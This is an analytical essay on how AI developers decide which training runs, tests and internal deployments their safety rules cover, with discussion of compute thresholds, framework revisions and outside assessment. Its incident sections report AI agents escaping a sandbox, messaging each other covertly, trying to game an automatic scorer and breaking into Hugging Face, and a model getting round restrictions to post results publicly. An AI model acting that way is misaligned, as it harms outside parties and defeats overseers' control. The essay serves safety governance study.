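A developer that classifies every part of an AI product can still overlook much of what it does with its models, such as training models it never releases, testing models with safeguards off, and letting staff use models before customers do. Any of these activities can cause harm, so the developer has to decide which ones its safety rules cover.

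Whether a training run counts as safety-relevant can depend on how much computing power it uses, how capable the model is or will probably become, or what the model can access during training.

### Counting operations

European and Californian law both classify AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic). The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold.

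The two laws count total training compute differently. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute for work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another model). SB 53 includes compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

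The difference can change the outcome of a case. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, a company that trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would use about 5.4 × 10^25 operations.

- Pre-training: 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁵
- Reinforcement learning: 3 × 10²⁵
- Synthetic data: 2 × 10²⁵

The company passes the European threshold during pre-training. For California, its total is under the threshold if the synthetic data is excluded (8.4 × 10²⁵) and just over if it is included (1.04 × 10²⁶).

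Even so, a compute threshold is very practical, because the developer can estimate a run's total compute before it starts, without testing anything.

But computing power has become a poor guide to ability. GPT-5 used less computing power for pre-training than the model before it, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

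If Kaplan counts compute the way the law does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were not "frontier models" in California, so SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish reports on them. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but the law would not require a less forthcoming company to do so. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the European Commission designate a model below its compute threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

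Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed in November that developers compare their models by a different measure, pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it reflects better training methods as well as bigger computers. Its main flaw is that it doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining, as the blogger thezvi also points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

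By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on the capability index that Anthropic uses internally. OpenAI's o3 had a higher, and so worse, loss of 0.902, but scored 149 after heavy reinforcement learning. A limit based only on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

### Capability and access

A capability trigger, such as a threshold in a frontier safety framework, avoids this problem. The developer tests checkpoints during the run or forecasts the result from smaller runs and earlier models.

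Test results are better evidence of a model's capabilities than forecasts, but they come later. A model can start a training run below the threshold and cross it between two tests. The test itself may also be dangerous, since a developer can only find out whether a model is good at hacking by letting it try to hack something. A forecast allows protection to start earlier, but it fails if the developer underestimates the model.

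Access means what the model can interact with during training or testing, such as a web browser, a code interpreter, the company's network or other copies of itself. A model that only answers test questions in plain text can do little damage during the test, however capable it is, but it might do a lot with a network connection. The developer knows what access it has granted before the run begins, so it doesn't need to predict anything about the model.

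Access alone is a crude criterion for deciding which runs count as safety-relevant. Developers now train models to write software and carry out tasks, which requires tools, so a rule covering every run with tools would include small experiments on weak models as well as a developer's largest runs. A model may also be able to obtain access that its developer did not grant.

### Why tests and internal use stayed outside

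Developers' early safety rules focused mainly on release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model that reached the "High" level of a dangerous capability needed adequate safeguards before deployment. Only the "Critical" level required safeguards during development, whether or not the company planned to release the model.

This was a reasonable way to grade risk while the main worry was misuse by customers, because an unreleased model has no customers. Its users are employees, whom the company knows and can dismiss. A model under test runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything else.

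Tests also need exemptions from some safeguards. If a filter blocks every hacking request, a test of hacking ability measures the filter instead of the model. But this justifies removing only the safeguards that would hide the ability. A monitor that alerts staff doesn't make the model worse at hacking, so a developer can keep the monitor running without spoiling the result.

The case for leaving out internal use was already weak in 2025. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) pointed out that developers may give internal models privileged uses, such as automating AI research. A model that secretly pursued its own aims could then influence its successors. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said its outside tests for scheming, situational awareness and cyber-offence came before broad internal deployment, while another said its outside safety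 tests came afterwards.

SB 53 requires large developers to tell California's emergency services office about their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. However, the duty covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a highly capable internal model trained with less computing power falls outside it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a practical reason to treat internal use as a separate stage. The company had let some staff use a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model did things that the existing tests had not caught. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but it spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions and posted them on a public site. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole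 sessions and then restored limited access.

OpenAI reasonably took this as support for releasing models gradually, since a small, closely watched group had found the problems before customers could. But it also means the staff were taking part in a safety test of a model that could reach the outside world and whose faults nobody yet knew.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The next day it disclosed a far more serious failure, in a test.

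OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) said that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off. Between 8 and 13 July, agents in the evaluation escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship, and a research prototype that did most of the damage and that OpenAI never meant to release.

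OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

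Unintended faults in the test made the task impossible for many of the agents, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI first said that the models had gone after the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk's team had far more evidence than OpenAI had offered at first, including some 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not include the earlier problems in training or OpenAI's response.

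A rule that applied only from the evaluation onward would have missed those earlier problems. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in May, and the prototype was trained partly while this unintended channel was open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that produced the prototype and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind had risen sharply as training went on.

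People also noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised an internal system, so it took the system offline and made repairs. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI explained that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which makes this partly a failure of classification.

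OpenAI already had safeguards that might have helped. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of the original level. OpenAI had built these safeguards for customers and had not applied them to research.

Monitoring had a similar gap. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), Pachocki says the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model. OpenAI's descriptions of its old monitoring scope don't quite agree. In a post on 18 August, it listed frontier reinforcement learning runs among the main things it had monitored, but in its technical report eight days later, it said the effort had focused on internal coding use "rather than research workloads". An auditor would therefore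 want a list of the runs the monitor covered.

The incident is a useful check on the three triggers.

| Trigger | When the developer knows the answer | How it would have treated the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Roughly, before the run | Probably much like Sol, since the two were similar in scale |
| Capability | After testing, or earlier by forecast | Strictly, but only if OpenAI had judged its ability correctly |
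| Access | Before the run, if the isolation holds | Strictly under a rule about tools, but not under a rule about direct internet access |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as similar in scale. This suggests that a compute threshold could not have distinguished between them, although OpenAI has not published the computing power used for either.

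The last row shows why we should measure what a model could reach if one layer of its isolation failed, rather than the access it was granted. The agents officially had no direct internet access. Nuclear plants grade their pipes in a similar way, by what would happen if they failed.

### The scope OpenAI set afterwards

OpenAI's new monitoring rule depends on both a model's capability and its access to tools. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August the company decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical cyber capabilities. It then extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

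Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the monitored activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that activity uses.

That expense explains why the company did not monitor everything, and it is a better reason than most for leaving some activities out. A developer that monitored a thousand small experiments on weak models would spend a fifth more on each and learn little about serious risk.

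Using a named model as the threshold has advantages, because staff know what Sol can do and the threshold stays the same unless someone openly changes it. But the post gives no test for when a new model has reached Sol's level, and OpenAI had just misjudged a model of that kind. A rule-out approach would help, with staff treating every model in a large training run as Sol's equal until tests showed it was weaker.

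Tool use is also an imperfect criterion for deciding what counts. Between August and November, the published requirement did not cover a Sol-level model using tools outside training and evaluation, for instance to prepare data. Such use would have been monitored only if other monitoring covered it.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy, and held back its largest planned run. That run restarted on 28 August under the new requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In late September, OpenAI published wider guidelines on containment, monitoring and records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

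Some evidence suggests that the wider monitoring works. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test, since the company had studied that incident closely when it expanded the system. A real event in September is more convincing, when a model in training reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

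Isolation failed again in the same event, two months after the first failure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's whole life into three stages and required the model to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

| Stage | What happens | Main protections |
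|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test the model in sandboxes, and frontier training has no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use the model for practical work, with wider access to the internet and company systems | The model's own alignment, controls around it, and live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company use it | The same, with alignment and controls mattering more as access widens |

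OpenAI now also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. This boundary is much wider than the one from April 2025, and it makes internal use a category with its own entry requirement.

However, the reviews happen when a model moves between stages, and the July prototype was never going to move. Safeguards for a model like that depend entirely on the standing rules for research. The technical report partly addresses this with a promise of alignment tests for models that OpenAI uses only internally, including those that serve as teachers for other models. A teacher can pass on misaligned behaviour even through data that look harmless, as the lists of numbers described earlier showed.

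### The research exemption in the AI Act

It is unsettled whether European law covers such tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems or models before they reach the market or go into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that, because of the exemption, the law does not cover this testing.

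Their argument is strongest for the prototype, which OpenAI was testing, had not sold and did not intend to sell. An evaluation inside the company's own research environment seems a clear case of "testing". The exemption also has a sensible purpose, because researchers would struggle to find out whether a model is dangerous if they first had to meet the requirements for a finished product.

There are at least three replies, of uneven strength.

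- The exclusion does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. OpenAI had planned the opposite, so this reply probably fails.
- The exclusion ends when a model reaches the market. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for Sol's launch, came out on 9 July, in the middle of the incident. If Sol went on sale in Europe that day, the exclusion may have covered its tests on 8 July but not those on 11 July.
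- Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything that happens during development were exempt.

The last reply seems the best, but it applies most naturally to models that the company sells. It would cover the development of Sol more easily than that of the prototype, which did the most harm but had no buyers.

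Recital 97 suggests that a provider's duties should not apply to a model it uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that helps write the code of a commercial product might not meet these conditions. An experiment in which a model ends up accessing someone else's accounts would probably not meet them either, though nobody could have known this when the experiment began. The Commission could settle much of the matter by saying that the exemption covers testing but not harm that testing causes elsewhere.

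### The case for assessing the whole run

Even a rule that covers every training run leaves open what an assessor should look at. Most outside tests examine the final checkpoint, or one close to it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this is not enough to find scheming, by which it means a model covertly pursuing harmful goals of its own while hiding them from its developer. The organisation tests models for such behaviour. Its argument goes roughly like this:

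1. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is also too obscure for people to follow.
2. A finished model may have both properties, while an earlier checkpoint lacked at least one of them.
3. Tests of the final checkpoint can therefore miss scheming that was visible during training.
4. Developers have little commercial reason to search for a fault that customers can't see, and their alignment teams are short of time.
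5. Even if a developer searches well, outsiders can't check its conclusion, because the evidence is secret.
6. Therefore independent assessors should examine the run as well as the result.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about this premise and that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge outside experiments. The rise in serious unauthorised communication during OpenAI's run is suggestive, since the warning was in the training records, but the finished prototype showed its habits on a large scale instead of hiding them. The case supports the weaker claim that a run's records can contain a warning months before anyone acts on it.

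The repaired GPT-4o described earlier is a more relevant example, because the standard questions no longer exposed its fault. Someone who had seen the record of the repair would have known where to look for it. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was scheming, so this example is also indirect support.

Premises 4 and 5 are more secure, and they don't depend on scheming. The Dallas radar facility and the grid companies' lists both showed why outsiders need to see the evidence behind a classification.

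Apollo Research proposes expanding assessors' access in three steps. In a *checkpoint evaluation*, assessors test copies of the model saved at different points in the training run, or give the developer tests to run. In a *data inspection*, they examine the training examples, the reinforcement learning tasks, the scoring and the model's attempts. This can show whether training rewarded bad behaviour, which a test on separate questions cannot establish. In a *process review*, the developer gives them a log of the problems it noticed and how it responded.

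The log matters because the repairs are also a kind of training. Suppose the share of a model's answers that contain a plan to fool the grader is 1% early in the run, 9% in the middle and 1% at the end. The developer may have fixed a faulty grader and gone back to a checkpoint from before the trouble. Or it may have continued the run and added examples of nicer-looking reasoning, in which case the model may have learned only to stop writing the plan down. The final score is 1% in both cases, so the log is the only way to tell which repair the developer made.

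### Cost, secrecy and unclear signals

Developers could object first to the time and resources these assessments require. Apollo Research answers that assessors can work while the run is in progress, so, unlike a test of the final model, an assessment need not delay a release. This answer does not cover the staff time and computing power involved, and Apollo gives no estimate of either. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, but it admits that they probably would not help developers much with debugging, since developers know their own systems better than outside assessors do.

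Secrecy is a harder problem. A developer can protect information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, by keeping the assessors' work on its own computers and limiting what leaves them. But an assessor can't unlearn a secret that fits into a sentence or two, such as a model's design or a training trick. Apollo Research relies on confidentiality agreements for such secrets and points out that financial auditors and chip factories routinely handle rivals' secrets. It also suggests starting with old runs, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. Both are sensible ways to develop the method, but assessing an old run gives little assurance about a newer model.

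The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to interpret the results. There is no agreed level of grader-fooling that should stop a run, and no way to measure how many repairs are too many. Apollo Research accepts this, and says that assessors need access to develop the science, but developers won't grant access until the science exists. A company or regulator could also do harm by treating a pass from an immature assessment as proof that a model was safe.

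For that reason, early assessments should not decide releases, but developers should still run them. Apollo Research itself suggests separating them from the release schedule at first. In the meantime, developers can preserve the evidence, because they won't be able to use better methods later on a checkpoint they deleted this year. OpenAI's September guidelines already recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

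*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes a trial now under way. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research examine selected checkpoints, training data and records of interventions. One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.

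## How AI developers have revised their own thresholds

AI developers can rewrite their own frontier safety frameworks. Between April 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI dropped one risk from its framework, narrowed a safeguard requirement by interpreting it, and put a model in its highest category for the first time while it was rewriting the rules. In November 2026, Anthropic declared one of its thresholds met because of what it expected to happen. The five questions about reclassification apply to all four cases, but the developers deserve some allowance because they wrote most of these rules before anyone had a model to try them on.

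### Persuasion leaves the list

In October 2023 OpenAI named persuasion among the risks it planned to track, alongside cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. Its first Preparedness Framework followed in December. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reports that under the framework OpenAI would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards, and would deploy only models that scored medium or below. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored medium on persuasion and low on everything else.

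In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It limited tracking to capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk also had to be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers needed a response from society as a whole. The company would address persuasion through its usage policies, its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse.

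It is reasonable to want thresholds for measurable things, but thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the criteria limit the framework to specific, named dangers. A model that slowly changed what millions of people believed could do great damage without meeting the immediacy criterion. OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, so they are not independent evidence that persuasion never belonged in the framework.

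Some changes went the other way. AI self-improvement, previously part of a broader autonomy category, got its own thresholds and requirements.

The revision also removed the levels "low" and "medium", because they "were not operationally involved" in OpenAI's work. This reason is odd, since the old rule allowed deployment only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. The new rule allows OpenAI to deploy a model with High capabilities once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The practical change may be smaller than it looks, because both rules permit a dangerous capability if the safeguards are good enough. But "medium" was a defined level, whereas OpenAI's leadership now decides what is sufficient, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group.

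Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's revision split safety experts, some of whom praised the company for publishing it voluntarily. One new clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are better than letting OpenAI make the change silently, but a rival's weaker safeguards are not evidence that OpenAI's own model has become safer.

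### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report on the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the new coding model belonged in that category, but said it "cannot rule out the possibility" because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers several requirements, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are meant to prevent harm by the model itself rather than by a malicious user. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the allegation was that OpenAI had violated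 the law as well as its own framework.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. According to the company, the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed.

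The framework contains the phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" in a table column that describes the risk, but the next column, which lists the safeguards, has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, because a safeguard against a danger that needs autonomy may seem pointless for a model without it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Before the dispute began, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, examined the same table and concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards. The post, written with no stake in this launch, supports each side a little, because it treated the wording as uncertain but favored the reading that OpenAI now rejects.

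Even on OpenAI's reading, its case is weak. The framework defines long-range autonomy as carrying out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end. These abilities overlap so much that it is hard to be confident the model lacks the first while being unsure whether it has the second.

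The test results are mixed:

- The model solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, against 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI took the results to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- It solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an outside security firm. This is the best evidence for OpenAI's position.
- Apollo Research found that it was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of that kind. However, Apollo's tasks were short and explicitly told the model to commit sabotage.

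OpenAI had used different standards of proof for hacking and autonomy. For hacking it took the rule-out approach, but for autonomy it waited for the model to demonstrate the ability. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, which is a reason to use the rule-out approach there too.

SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law requires little beyond honesty about the current plan. OpenAI could easily have added one sentence to the table before the launch. Instead, it published its interpretation in the launch document for the model that benefited from it.

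California's Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have settled the matter since. OpenAI's position has stayed consistent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published seven months later, explains that the framework requires safeguards for internal use because of that model's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously".

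### The first Critical model

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. OpenAI had not yet specified them, but expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

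The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the question of whether a model had already got that far. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. The first definition probably does not fit, because three flaws in two companies' systems are too few to count as "many". The second fits better, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and they worked out how by themselves. Whether that is enough depends on how hardened the target was and how new the strategy was.

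OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) puts earlier models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", at High. It does not mention the research prototype that did most of the damage in July. In February OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out the level above High for GPT-5.3-Codex. After July, it would have struggled to rule out that level for the prototype. OpenAI's framework may partly explain the omission, because its testing rules mostly concern deployments and OpenAI never planned to deploy the prototype. But the rules also cover important agents used only inside the company, and they let OpenAI test a model during development if forecasts suggest severe risk.

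The August post was about another model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI stressed that its new safety measures were part of a general tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach.

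On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of those flaws in training, so the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

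The company chose a stricter classification based on new evidence. Irregular's tests had produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which the company could have cited as a reason to stay at High.

The objection is that OpenAI halted only some of the work, although the framework used the word "halt". It continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls, restarted its largest run four days before it announced the designation, and released Astra two days after the announcement. OpenAI could answer that the framework required a halt only until the company had specified the safeguards, which it had done by then, and that it judged them sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety work.

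That answer may satisfy the text. But it means that OpenAI decided what the Critical level required in the same weeks that it was deciding whether Astra had reached it. A company in that position is tempted to specify whatever safeguards it can build in time. Nobody outside OpenAI had approved the standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, also relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that normally applies it. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

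Version 2 still seems to be the current framework in early December 2026. The September announcement linked to the April 2025 revision, and in November OpenAI described safety reviews and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) in a blog post. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before an update.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). This framework depends on the legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping the two documents separate lets a company promise more than the law requires. It may also make the extra promises easier to change, since a regulator will look first at the legal document.

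### Anthropic's research threshold

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by dramatically accelerating progress. In March 2025 Anthropic split this into two thresholds with different safeguards. It would treat the acceleration threshold as crossed if it observed or projected two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic measured progress by effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power. It estimated the average pace at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold in one year.

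Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, and committed to publishing regular risk reports. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That argument has some force, but Anthropic could just as easily have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. This revision matters more than the rewording of any threshold, because a threshold has little effect if crossing it doesn't require the developer to stop anything.

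In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. According to Axios, the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. METR later reviewed the report and said it understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met its acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones.

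The doubling METR estimated resembles the "two years in one" threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy, but METR measured task performance relative to a recent period, whereas the policy used effective compute and an older period. METR's estimate therefore does not prove that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

A sceptic could still say that the forecast was convenient, because relying on future models let Anthropic accept the stricter label without conceding that its August report had been wrong about current ones. But the policy had allowed for projections since 2024, so Anthropic did not invent this option for the occasion. Acting on a forecast is also more cautious, because safeguards introduced only after acceleration is observed arrive late.

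Outsiders can't easily decide between these readings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. That concern is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's summary of data they cannot see.

### Revising a young framework

The five questions give different results for the four cases.

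| | Persuasion, April 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Astra, August and September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence? | A new definition of severe harm | Proxy tests of autonomy, but nothing new about the rule | Yes, including working attacks | Yes, but much of it is secret |
| Who decided? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, after an outside assessment |
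| When? | The day before it released its o3 model | In the launch document | First warning four weeks before release | Five days after METR's study |
| Which direction? | Both | Stricter grade, narrower safeguards | Stricter | Stricter |
| Past results restated? | Old scores stand, but the framework stopped requiring new ones | No | Earlier models stayed at High | The stated basis leaves the August report alone |

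Developers defend revising their frameworks on the ground that nobody could have written good rules in 2023. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document" that it expects to keep updating as it learns. This is a good defence of some changes. If nobody could have amended the framework, OpenAI's 2023 guesses about Critical models would have stayed in force even after it had seen what real ones could do. Much of what OpenAI did in 2026, such as monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, went beyond what the 2025 text specified.

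The opposing view is that a commitment matters only when keeping it requires a sacrifice. A developer gives up nothing by promising to halt while no model is near the threshold. If the developer rewrites the promise as soon as a model gets there, the promise never restrained anyone, and rivals and lawmakers who relied on it were misled.

Both arguments are partly right, and one can choose between them in a given case by comparing what the old text would have required with what the company did. With Astra, OpenAI delayed training, paid for extra monitoring and held back its largest run for weeks, so the old commitment had some effect even though the company did not follow it fully. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the disputed requirement had no visible effect. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause also fits the critics' view, although it did so openly, in a new version of the policy.

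AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC, which approves a reactor's grading method before the operator uses it. They could still follow the same order by publishing a revised rule before testing the model it will apply to, and keeping the old rule in force until then. A developer could still weaken its framework, but it could not fit the rule to results it had already seen.

### What a version history can show

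A version history, the dated record of a document's changes, is good evidence of what the document said and the order in which it changed. Anyone can compare the 2023 and 2025 frameworks, see that persuasion was removed, and check the date of the change against the release of o3. A version history can also show that a developer missed a revision it had expected to make, as with the update that was due before the first Critical model.

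Published documents can't show why a developer made a change or who argued against it. OpenAI's change log for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework gives a reason for removing the lower levels, but only internal records could show whether that was the real reason.

The Preparedness Framework's revision history does not mention the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because OpenAI put its interpretation in a system card and did not change the framework's table. The tests used to assess a threshold can also change without a revision to the framework. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI introduced a set of simulated network attacks, enlarged it several times and replaced its collection of hacking puzzles. This changed the evidence needed to reach High, though the definition stayed the same. Each of these changes may have been an improvement, and OpenAI disclosed them in its system cards, but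 someone who read only the framework would not have known about them.

Even a carefully kept log may not show readers what changed if the old text is unavailable. The log for the Astra system card records that on 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, and removed a chart comparing the results "to reduce confusion". The entry discloses the removal, but only someone who saved the first version can see what the chart showed.

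## How an auditor should decide what to examine

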